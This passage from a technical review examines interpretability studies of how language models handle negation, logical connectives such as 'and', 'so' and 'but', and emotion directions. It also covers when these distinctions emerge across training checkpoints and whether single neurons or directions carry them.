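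These neurons tended to favour the same few candidates within a category even when the excluded answer changed, which is a problem for the idea that the models construct the meaning of a negated phrase. A model that favours "Paris" whenever the question excludes a capital city will look as if it has constructed "not Madrid", but it will fail when it has to exclude Paris. The models did repeat their original answer more often when it was also their most common response to negated questions in that category. Similarly, Llama may promote "America" for "not in Asia" because it is a default contrast to Asia, not because the model has worked out what the phrase excludes. To find out, researchers would need to exclude several different places in turn and check whether the promoted words change accordingly.

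Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to shortcut heads that override a correct signal, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to suppression that is too weak. In failed cases, the attention of the head described above fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The two explanations may overlap, since a late head that still attends to "Spain" despite "not" could be called either a shortcut head or a weakly suppressed one. When the change in the 256 neurons was doubled, Gemma stopped giving the original answer in about 41% of failed cases, so weak suppression is at least part of the explanation for Gemma's failures.

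The failures remain common in recent assistants. When Yoon and colleagues added a negation to questions that the models had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the assistant version of one of the base models above, 71%. The Llama figure can't be compared directly with the base model's 50.5% accuracy, because the assistants gave open-ended answers to different questions. Some of the questions are also strange, so an assistant may take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error and answer the question that the user probably meant.

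### A smaller circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) located the processing of negation in GPT-2 small, a much smaller base model with 12 layers. They generated 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, then replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with its output on the affirmative version. Replacing heads in layers 4 to 6 had the largest effects, especially head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4.

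This is between a third and half of the way through the network, as is layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers. Hatua's study of negated sentiment instead pointed to the last layer of GPT-2 small, but it used a measurement that favours late layers.

What the heads do is less clear, partly because of how Al Mofael and colleagues scored the model. For a target token $t$ after an affirmative text $a$ and a negated text $n$, they computed

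$$\mathrm{NES} = \log p(t \mid a) - \log p(t \mid n)$$

and counted every positive score as a failure. A score is positive when negation makes the target less likely. If the target is "Paris" after "The capital of France is", a model that understands "not" should produce exactly this result. The template about capitals had a mean score of 2.04, so negation typically made the target about 7.7 times less likely, yet the study reports a failure rate of 100%. For targets that are true of the affirmative sentence, the sensitivity measure used for Llama would generally count the same shift as a success. These failure rates therefore don't show that GPT-2 ignores negation.

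The ablation results are also hard to interpret. Removing the selected heads raised the score on sentences about abilities, while removing random heads had little effect, so the selected heads influence the prediction. But on xNot360, an outside set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, removing the selected heads slightly lowered the average score, from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads interact differently with natural text. The heads may also have little to do with negation outside the templates.

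### Beyond one kind of sentence

Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit negation words such as "not", "no" and "cannot", in fixed templates. They did not test words such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". The model always had to complete their templates with an example of something, so associations like the one between "amphibian" and "frog" were more likely than usual to interfere.

Base models can do much better on a different task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether negated statements about the locations of cities were true. The score, $d'$, measures how well a model's answers separate true statements from false ones, with zero being chance and 4.54 the maximum here. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 both reached the maximum, although the Qwen3 base model had completed only 55.7% of the negated prompts correctly in the previous experiment. This task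 may have been easier because "true" and "false" aren't as closely associated with a particular concept as "frog" is with "amphibian".

Other base models did badly. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88. Both answered "false" almost every time, but $d'$ also depends on how strongly a model leans towards each answer. The negative score means Apertus tended to lean more towards "true" when a negated statement was false than when it was true. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. Next-token prediction can therefore be enough for a model to judge negated statements correctly, but it isn't always.

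Laubrock argues that even OLMo 2 and Apertus had combined the facts with the negation before fine-tuning, because linear probes on their activations perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones. The probes don't establish this, because every statement in the set was negated and was therefore true exactly when the city and country did not match. A probe could separate the statements using only whether the city and country matched, even if the activations contained no information about "not".

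A second test in the same study suggests the opposite. Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements as truer than true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), which suggests that the models' general truth direction ignored the negation. After fine-tuning, the probe tended to score the true statements higher. In OLMo 2, copying the activations at the statement's tokens from the fine-tuned model into layer 12 of the base model produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's problem was therefore at least partly in how it represented the statement, not only in how it turned that representation into an answer.

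In ordinary sentences, a model also has to identify the scope of a negation, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. In *The soup was not good, so Anna left*, "not" applies to "good" but not to "Anna left". In the amphibian template, "not" always applies to the phrase that follows, so a model doesn't need to work out where the negation ends.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested negation scope on sentences from real reviews. They used the base model GPT-J-6B and the post-trained model Qwen3-4B. They gave each model ten solved examples of a task, extracted a vector from its activations, and inserted this vector while the model processed a new sentence without examples. If the vector captures the task, the model should then perform it.

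This worked in up to about 90% of cases in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen for finding the negation word. It worked in at most about half of cases, and often in almost none, for identifying the scope. These percentages cover only sentences the model had handled correctly when it saw the ten examples. Producing several words correctly is harder than producing one, but asking only for the last word of the scope didn't solve the problem.

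Detecting "not" therefore seems easier for these models than reporting its scope (what it applies to). But a model could use scope when predicting the next word and still be unable to mark it on request, just as many people use negation correctly but can't define its scope. A more direct test would move "not" between clauses, as in "The soup was good, so Anna did not leave", and check whether the model's predictions about the soup and about Anna change separately.

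## Neurons that respond to connectives, and circuits that apply logical rules

"Not" acts on a single statement, whereas connectives such as "and", "if" and "because" relate two, so a model has to combine information about both. Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, give a simple example of a unit that does this for "and":

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

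If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, $y$ is 1 only when both statements are true. A neuron that only detects the word "and" would have the same activation whatever the statements were. Shin and Matzinger designed this unit by hand, so it shows what a logic neuron could look like but doesn't show that language models contain one. They also built an attention layer that does something similar, so logical operations don't have to take place in neurons.

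### A GPT-2 neuron that fires on "and" and "but"

The closest candidate in a base model is N2, a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) labels it "clausal continuation" because it fires on "and", "but" and "also" in mid-clause and does not fire at clause boundaries. Balogh ran 512,000 tokens of encyclopedia text through the model, counted a neuron as firing when its activation was more than 0.1 away from zero, and compared firing rates across kinds of token.

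N2 fired on 88.4% of all tokens, so it would fire on nearly nine in ten occurrences of "and" even if its firing had nothing to do with the word. If "and", "but" and "also" made up 5% of the text and N2 fired on every one of them, they would still account for less than 6% of its firing. Balogh gives no firing rates for these words, so we can't tell whether N2 fires more often on them than on other words in mid-clause. The 12% of tokens where N2 doesn't fire are more informative, and Balogh describes those in terms of clause boundaries, not connectives.

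The label has also changed. Earlier the same year, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) called the same neuron "General punctuation" and reported a firing rate of 78.3%. The rates probably differ because the earlier paper counted only positive activations, while the later paper also counts some slightly negative ones as firing. Activations of GPT-2's neurons can go down to about −0.17. Balogh chose the earlier labels by looking at the tokens on which each neuron fired most, and warned that they had not been independently validated.

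Balogh's interventions don't establish what N2 does. It is one of seven neurons that tend to fire together when the layer's MLP contributes little. Removing the whole MLP's output raised perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, by 10.1% at tokens where all seven fired and by 43.3% where none did. This suggests that the seven neurons respond to how routine the text is. But the earlier of the two papers associates short grammatical words such as "the" and "to" with none of the seven firing, while the later one associates them with all seven firing.

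Balogh never removed N2 alone. In one experiment, Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons with the most apparent influence on each of 20 factual prompts, and N2 was usually among them. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, but the result is not evidence about connectives.

### Separating the word from its logical role

N2's pattern fits clause structure at least as well as logic. A neuron for logical conjunction could respond to both "and" and "but", since "A but B" is true exactly when both A and B are true. But "also" doesn't join statements, and "and" in mid-clause often joins only nouns, as in "bread and butter". When "and" joins two full statements, as in "The soup was cold and Anna left", it comes at a clause boundary. A neuron for conjunction should be active there, so N2's inactivity at that position, if real, is evidence against the logical interpretation.

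Separating these explanations requires comparing the same word with and without its logical role, and comparing different words that have the same role. The table shows how four kinds of neuron would respond to the word in bold.

| Sentence | Detects "so" | Detects the start of a clause | Active in mid-clause, like N2 | Detects a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold, **so** Anna left | fires | fires | silent | fires |
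| The soup was **so** cold | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| The soup was cold; Anna **therefore** left | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| The soup was cold **when** Anna left | silent | fires | silent | silent |

Each kind of neuron has a different pattern, but the first sentence alone is not enough to distinguish a neuron that responds to "so" from one that responds to clause starts or to consequences.

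A real experiment would need many sentences of each type, and would have to measure activations after the connective as well as at it. A language model reads from left to right, so when it processes "and" in "Anna ordered soup and", it hasn't yet read whether the next word is "bread" or "Ben". No neuron's activation at that point can show whether "and" joins two foods or two statements. Changing the activation of a neuron that responds to consequences should also affect the model's choice between "left" and "stayed" after "The soup was cold, so Anna".

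### "Because", "so" and "but"

Very few studies examine how individual neurons respond to "if", "because" and "although", and none discussed here isolates a neuron for any of these words. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) lists neurons for articles, verb tense and syntactic phrases, and reports that articles, a small fixed set of words, depend on fewer neurons than nouns do. Connectives are also a fairly small set, so they might also need only a few neurons, but some of the survey's evidence comes from translation models, which were trained on a different task.

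*Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) tested GPT-2 XL, a base model, on sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because he was violent" and "Gary feared Anna because she was violent". The paper ranked neurons by how strongly each pushed the final prediction towards one answer over another, and the top five contributed far more than the rest. Both sentences contain "because", and only the verb changes the likely cause, so the experiment concerns the causes that verbs imply, not the meaning of "because".

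Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, did swap the connective. Their prompts offer two possible endings and then begin a sentence. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". They looked for the connections between heads and MLPs that matter for this choice. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, they estimated the effect of copying its signal from the "so" run into the "but" run:

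$$g(e) \approx \left(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\right)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in each run, $L$ is the difference between the logits of the two endings, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive that difference is to changes at $v$. About 200 connections were enough to recover roughly 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending.

Miao and Kan repeated this for 13 relations, including reason ("because"), contrast and sequence in time. The circuits for different relations typically shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, so there is little sign of a separate circuit for each connective. Some of this overlap may come from the format, because the model chooses between two endings in every prompt. Each relation also has one standard connective in these prompts, so the experiment can't separate the word "so" from the idea of a consequence. Replacing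 "so" with "therefore" would help to separate them.

A more serious limitation for our purposes is that Miao and Kan fine-tuned their model, GPT-2 Medium, on other examples of the same task before they looked for circuits. The circuits therefore don't show what training on next-token prediction alone produces. Even after fine-tuning, the model chose the right ending only about 80% of the time.

### How Gemma finds a rule, a fact and an answer

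Base models provide better evidence when a problem requires them to apply a rule. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied Mistral 7B and the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. They did not fine-tune these models on logic, but put four or six solved examples in the prompt, followed by a problem like this one:

*A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?*

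The model should begin its answer with "A is true", then cite the rule and conclude that C is true. Hong and colleagues concentrated on the first letter, "A", which the model can get right only if it has already found the relevant rule and chosen the fact that supports the conclusion. Gemma 2 9B got the whole proof right on about 83% of problems with "or", and Mistral on about 70%.

To find the components involved, Hong and colleagues changed only the letter in the question, from C to E. The correct first letter then changes from A to D. They patched activations from one version into the other and measured the effect on the logits of the two letters. In Gemma 2 9B this led them to 13 attention heads, which work in four steps:

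1. At the letter C in the question, four heads find the rule that ends in C. Head 19.11 gives over 85% of its attention to that letter in "A or B implies C".
2. Three heads copy this information to the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to write. Head 23.6 gives about half its attention to the C in the question.
3. At the colon, four heads find the relevant fact. Head 26.12 gives about 60% of its attention to "A is true".
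4. Two heads select the letter to write. Head 30.9 gives about 80% of its attention to "A".

The percentages in steps 2 to 4 leave out attention to the solved examples.

To test whether these 13 heads are sufficient, the researchers let them run normally and fixed all other heads at their activations from the question about E. The model recovered 94% of its normal preference for A over D. A score of −100% would mean a preference for the wrong letter, D, as strong as the normal one for A. When the researchers also fixed the heads for one step, the score fell to −97% for finding the rule, −40% for copying, 17% for finding the fact and −111% for selecting the letter. All four groups are therefore necessary for this circuit to work.

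Another test supports the description of the first step. Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. They then took the signals that determine where attention heads attend in the rules from the swapped version and patched them into the original. Patching the heads for step 1 had the largest effects and weakened the model's preference for the right answer, as one would expect if the patch directed those heads to the wrong rule.

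MLPs had little effect in these experiments, apart from the one in the first layer. This doesn't rule out logic neurons, because the comparison can detect only activity that depends on the question. If a neuron evaluated "A or B" in the same way whichever letter the question asked about, its activation would be identical in both runs, and patching it would do nothing. The two prompts are also identical up to the question, so the comparison can't detect any reasoning the model does before that point. It therefore can't alone establish Hong and colleagues' claim that the models reason lazily, doing little until they see the question.

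### Whether the model uses "and" and "or"

The four steps can solve the example without using the meaning of "or". Since one true premise is enough, the model only has to find a true fact that belongs to the relevant rule. The larger Gemma model also had to solve problems with "and", so Hong and colleagues could test the connective directly. They kept one premise true and the other false, and changed only "or" to "and". The right answer to the example then begins "B is false" instead of "A is true", because one false premise now stops the rule from applying.

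Two heads in layer 23 attended to the relevant rule, particularly to its "and" or "or". Patching their output between the "and" and "or" versions of the prompt strongly affected which fact the model chose. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, this is good evidence that a base model uses the difference between the two connectives.

It is less clear that these heads represent the logical operations. They could simply select the true premise after "or" and the false premise after "and", which always works here because the researchers left out cases where both premises are true or both are false. The experiment also had no paraphrases such as "at least one of A and B", so the heads may respond to the words themselves. Hong and colleagues did not find such heads in the 9B model, but they tested it only on "or" problems, where it didn't need them.

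In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 kinds of logical rule on post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. A typical prompt was "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. Information also collected at tokens that end a segment, much as sentiment collects at commas in GPT-2 and Pythia.

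Patching activations at "or" and the other operators had almost no effect. The two prompts contained the same operators and differed only in the truth of one fact, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore operators. Chen and colleagues found heads that look up truth values. When they disabled 64 of these in the 14B Qwen model, the correct answer's lead in probability fell by 0.74 on average, whereas disabling 64 heads outside the identified groups raised it by 0.04. In Mistral, disabling heads outside the groups also did serious damage, so the evidence for specialised heads is much weaker there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the MLPs compute.

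Models trained on logic problems show what a transformer can learn from that task, but they are a poor guide to what it learns from ordinary text. Hong and colleagues trained small transformers only on their two-rule problems, and a three-layer one reached 100% accuracy with a different method from the one in a base model. It had computed part of the answer by its second layer, and subtracting a single direction made it answer for the wrong rule. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, likewise fine-tuned GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic before analysing it.

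### Syllogisms and the effect of content

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) compared syllogisms written with letters to syllogisms written with words in GPT-2 Medium, without fine-tuning. When the terms are letters such as A and B, the model's knowledge of the world can't help or interfere. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model succeeds if it gives C a higher logit than B.

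GPT-2 predicts C largely by suppressing B. Some fairly early heads promote B, because "B" followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B appears twice. Head 11.10 then attends from C to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's logit, and later heads carry this signal and information about C to the end of the prompt. Lowering a repeated word's logit resembles the copy suppression that researchers had already found in GPT-2.

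The circuit also worked when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, or "All ... are" with equivalent wording such as "Each ... is", so it doesn't depend on the exact word "all". However, they tested only valid syllogisms. A circuit that rules out the repeated term would probably also choose C after "All A are B. Some B are C", which doesn't imply that all A are C. Across the 15 valid forms they tried, accuracy ranged from 43% to 84% on the five with only positive statements, and from 4% to 59% on the ten with a negative statement. A model that had learned general rules for "all", "some" and "no" should do better.

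The mechanism seems to come from next-token prediction. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium with a version fine-tuned on argumentative texts and found almost the same activation patterns in both.

The content of the syllogisms affects the result, though. The researchers replaced the letters with words to make syllogisms with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") or false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Removing the circuit's heads impaired the model on both kinds. Keeping only those heads largely restored performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, so the model must also use other heads in the second case.

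They also replaced the subject, such as "men" or "pilots", which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. When the terms were letters, the logit difference in favor of the right answer changed by 0.00 on average. When they were words, it fell by 0.66 on average, with a large standard deviation of 1.27. GPT-2 therefore does not rely only on the form of the argument.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its claims are believable. Their results from other models suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

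| Model | Letters | Words, true premises | Words, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen did worse when the premises were false, as expected from belief bias, but both Pythia models did better. For Pythia 410M, replacing letters with words lowered accuracy by at least 48 points, far more than the difference in accuracy between true and false premises. Associations between particular words probably interfere with the circuit even when they are unrelated to whether a premise is true.

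## When these distinctions appear during training

Researchers can't tell from a finished model the order in which it learned things. Llama has some components that promote "frog" after "not an amphibian" and others that promote "dog", and either set could have developed first. Components that mattered early may also have disappeared before training ended. Researchers can investigate this by running the same test on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Few developers publish checkpoints, so the evidence comes from a handful of open models.

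### Steering towards anger in CrystalCoder

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for emotion directions in CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints taken every 15,000 training steps. The checkpoints were trained to predict the next token, but the researchers fine-tuned each one on dialogue before testing it, so the tested models were not pure next-token predictors.

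They had ChatGPT write 1,500 short scenarios for six emotions. One of the anger scenarios is about someone who cuts in line without apologising. They paired each scenario for the target emotion with one for a different emotion, and put both into a template that ends with a phrase like "The intensity of anger is:". At every checkpoint they then found and tested a direction in four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each text, giving $h_i^+$ for the target emotion and $h_i^-$ for the other one.
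2. Compute the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ and normalise them.
3. Take the first principal component of these differences as the emotion direction $v$.
4. Add $40v$ to the activations in the top ten layers while the model writes a reply.

ChatGPT rated how angry the replies were. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the ratings rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training. A suitable prompt could make the model express anger well before steering could.

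That last result shows that the late onset isn't when the model learned what anger is. It may not be when an anger direction formed, either. Principal component analysis always returns a direction, even if the differences are mostly noise. At early checkpoints the first component explained about as much variance as the next few, and the anger direction aligned little with the model's activations until 48% of training. Steering could therefore have failed because the method had not found the right direction. The template also names the emotion just before the last token, so part of what the method found may be a direction for the word "anger".

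The fine-tuning makes it harder to tell when the distinction appeared. She and her colleagues fine-tuned the model because the base model often gave irrelevant replies. In response to an insult, for example, it wrote about a New Zealand band's new album. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on a set of science questions by at most 2.7 percentage points at any checkpoint, which suggests that it added little knowledge, but the questions have nothing to do with emotion. A later checkpoint may also learn more from the same dialogues, so the jump at 68% could be the point at which light fine-tuning became enough for the model to answer an insult as a participant in the conversation. It is also unclear how light the fine-tuning was. The researchers say they used a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list imply only about 530,000.

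ChatGPT rated each reply against a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final checkpoint, which it was told to count as a 10. An early checkpoint that expressed anger in a different style could therefore get a low score. The reference reply also differs between emotions, which weakens comparisons between them, since a 5 for sadness and a 5 for anger may not be equally strong.

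The judge can't be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, She and colleagues steered the checkpoints towards correct answers on four reasoning tests and measured accuracy directly. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only later, and on two of the tests it helped only at the final checkpoint. With this method, the model does seem to become steerable only late in training.

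In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) steered base checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B without any fine-tuning. They studied four character traits (evil, impolite, sycophantic and humorous). Impoliteness, which they defined as a rude or hostile tone, is the closest of these to anger. They described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text, rather than giving it instructions. They then averaged the activations for coherent continuations that showed the trait and subtracted the average for the opposite trait.

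Steering with these vectors worked after about 0.22% of training. The true onset could be even earlier, because the model did not write well enough before that point for the method to work. Results varied a lot by trait. Steering toward "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward "humorous" hardly worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used a language model as judge, but they compared its ratings with those of people and a second model, and tested random directions as a control.

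The two studies differ in model, concept and method, so we can't say which difference accounts for the gap between 0.22% and 68%. Steering strength is one candidate. Moskvoretskii et al. scaled each vector to the typical activation length at that checkpoint, because this length changes substantially during training, whereas She et al. added $40v$ at every checkpoint. If early activations were much shorter, the same addition may have garbled the text instead of making it angry. Running the OLMo method on CrystalCoder's checkpoints, with anger as the trait, would show how much of the delay comes from the method.

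### Negation gets worse before it gets better

Zhou and colleagues ran their negation test on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, which were trained only to predict the next token. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose and levelled off. The finished model answers 54.0% of these prompts correctly.

A simple model shows why accuracy might fall while the network is learning. Let $a$ be the amount by which "amphibian" favours "frog" over "dog", and $n$ the amount by which "not" shifts the balance towards "dog". The difference between the logits of "dog" and "frog" is then

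$$\Delta(P_+) = -a, \qquad \Delta(P_-) = -a + n$$

The model answers the positive prompt correctly if $a > 0$ and the negated one correctly if $n > a$. In an untrained network, both quantities are close to zero, and accuracy on both kinds of prompt should be about 50%. If training increases $a$ first, the model gets better at positive prompts and worse at negated ones. If $n = 0$, the model gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so accuracy on negated prompts falls by as much as accuracy on positive prompts rises. Accuracy on negated prompts recovers only when $n$ starts to catch up with $a$.

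Zhou and colleagues also report that OLMo 2 was sensitive to negation early in training. This fits the same account, because sensitivity requires only $n > 0$. But as with the finished models, "not" might only have made the model less confident.

The curve therefore suggests that the model learned the shortcut before it learned to use negation effectively. It doesn't show which components were responsible. Zhou and colleagues say only that the late attention heads behind the shortcut could have formed at this stage. Disabling those heads at each checkpoint would test this. If they did form then, disabling them should start to improve accuracy on negated prompts at about the time the unmodified model's accuracy falls.

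Other evidence also suggests that models learn simple associations first. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of Pythia checkpoints with two simple statistics of the training text: how common each token is, and how often it follows the token before it. Early in training, the models came to match both closely, and their loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. If a model makes the frog mistake at this stage, the cause can't be an association between "amphibian" and "frog", because predicting from the prompt's last token, "a", ignores both "amphibian" and "not". Models probably learn common word pairs first, then associations across a sentence, then the effect of "not" on those associations.

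*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar order in small transformers trained only to predict the next token of artificial sequences. The sequences paired subjects with attributes, and true pairs tended to appear alongside other true pairs. The networks quickly memorised the individual pairs and more slowly developed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The sequences contain no negation and are far simpler than real text, so the result is only an analogy for OLMo 2.

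### Following features with crosscoders

To follow a feature through training, researchers need to recognise it at different checkpoints. Separate sparse autoencoders don't allow this directly, because each one learns its own set of directions. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. If $h^{(c)}$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ for some token, the crosscoder approximates it as

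$$h^{(c)} \approx D^{(c)} z$$

All checkpoints share the same list of feature activations $z$, but each checkpoint has its own directions $D^{(c)}$. A feature's direction can therefore rotate during training while the feature keeps its identity. If the feature is absent at a checkpoint, its direction there shrinks towards zero.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders on three base models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For each feature $i$ they estimated the effect $E_i^{(c)}$ of removing it on the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated what share of the feature's total effect fell at each checkpoint:

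$$R_i^{(c)} = \frac{|E_i^{(c)}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{(c')}|}$$

The table gives these shares for four features. The checkpoints are at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens for Pythia, and at 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

| What the feature responds to | Model | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | Pythia | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | Pythia | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
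| Prepositions | Pythia | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Relative pronouns in five languages | BLOOM | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The first feature faded, the third emerged late and the fourth persisted. In general, features for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Its features kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, so the way a model does a task can change while its accuracy stays constant.

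BLOOM provides the closest evidence about connectives. Its early checkpoints had separate features for conjunctions in different languages, which later merged into multilingual features. A feature shared between "and" and its translations can't depend on one spelling, but it may still track a part of speech instead of a logical relation. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that naming features from example texts is partly subjective.

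Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network and decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and typically appeared in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That percentage understates their persistence, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that forms at that point must be present in nearly all of those to exceed 60%.

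More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest ($r = 0.31$ across 100 features, with complexity rated by a language model). In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. A model needs this kind of structural information to determine the scope of "not", although neither crosscoder study tested negation or emotion.

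### Sudden or gradual?

Ge and colleagues found that some features formed abruptly and others slowly in the same network. Whether a particular distinction seems to form abruptly or slowly depends heavily on the measure.

Some measures have a threshold, so they can jump even when the model changes gradually. In the model of negation above, $n$ could grow smoothly, yet the answer to a given prompt would switch from "frog" to "dog" when $n$ passes $a$. If $a$ is similar for many prompts, accuracy will jump. Steering can produce the same effect, because a direction may gain influence for a long time before it changes which words the model writes. CrystalCoder's checkpoints were 15,000 steps apart, so a rise that looks sudden between two of them might have taken thousands of steps.

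When a concept seems to appear also depends on which directions a researcher uses to look for it. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B and applied it to earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of its concepts, which concerned academic subjects such as physics and law, were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose and fell, with a jump of 55.9 percentage points between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Some of this movement may come from directions rotating during training, because an autoencoder fitted to the final directions can miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint represents along a different one. Such rotations can be large. The earliest OLMo 3 trait vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished assistant.

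A distinction can be clearly present in the activations before it affects the output. The logit of a token $v$ depends on the final activation $h$ and on an output vector $w_v$, which the model also has to learn. If the output vectors for "is" and "are" don't yet differ along the direction in which $h$ encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the model can't use that information to choose between them.

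*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) showed that a model's activations can encode a distinction before its output vectors use it. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia 6.9B's activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. In small models that differed only in how fast the output vectors $w_v$ learned, slower learning led to a larger early gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

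This lag could affect the early part of the OLMo 2 negation curve, which is based on logits. It probably doesn't explain the late onset in CrystalCoder, because in Pythia the output vectors changed most within about the first 1% of training and the outputs largely caught up soon afterwards.

The 68% figure is best understood as the point at which one method of steering began to work on lightly fine-tuned checkpoints. To find when the anger distinction itself appears, researchers would need to test closely spaced checkpoints without fine-tuning them. They would need to use both a probe and a continuous measure of steering, such as the change in the logit of "angry". If the probe improved slowly while steered replies changed abruptly, the abrupt change would come from the step between representing anger and writing angrily.

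## Whether single neurons or directions carry the distinctions

Experiments so far have found sentiment in one unit of a recurrent network and along a direction in GPT-2. They have found negation in attention heads and groups of MLP neurons. Some of this variety comes from the methods, since a researcher who searches for directions will report a direction. But a model can represent a property clearly without having a single neuron for it.

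### A sentiment direction without a sentiment neuron

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons. Let $s$ be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let $f$ be 1 if the text is about food and 0 otherwise. The activations are

$$a_1 = 6f + 1 + s, \qquad a_2 = 6f + 1 - s$$

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was good | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The soup was bad | 6 | 8 | −2 |
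| The film was good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The film was bad | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The difference $a_1 - a_2 = 2s$ gives the right sentiment every time, so sentiment lies along the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Neither neuron is selective for sentiment. Neuron 1 is more active for the bad soup than for the good film, and no threshold on it classifies more than three of the four texts correctly. If $f$ ranged over the whole numbers from 0 to 9, the best threshold would classify 55% of the texts correctly, while the difference would still classify all of them correctly. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would probably call both food neurons.

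Ablation would be misleading here too. If we fix neuron 1 at its average value of 4, the difference becomes negative for both soup texts and positive for both film texts, so it no longer indicates sentiment, even though neuron 1 was not a sentiment neuron.

### More features than neurons

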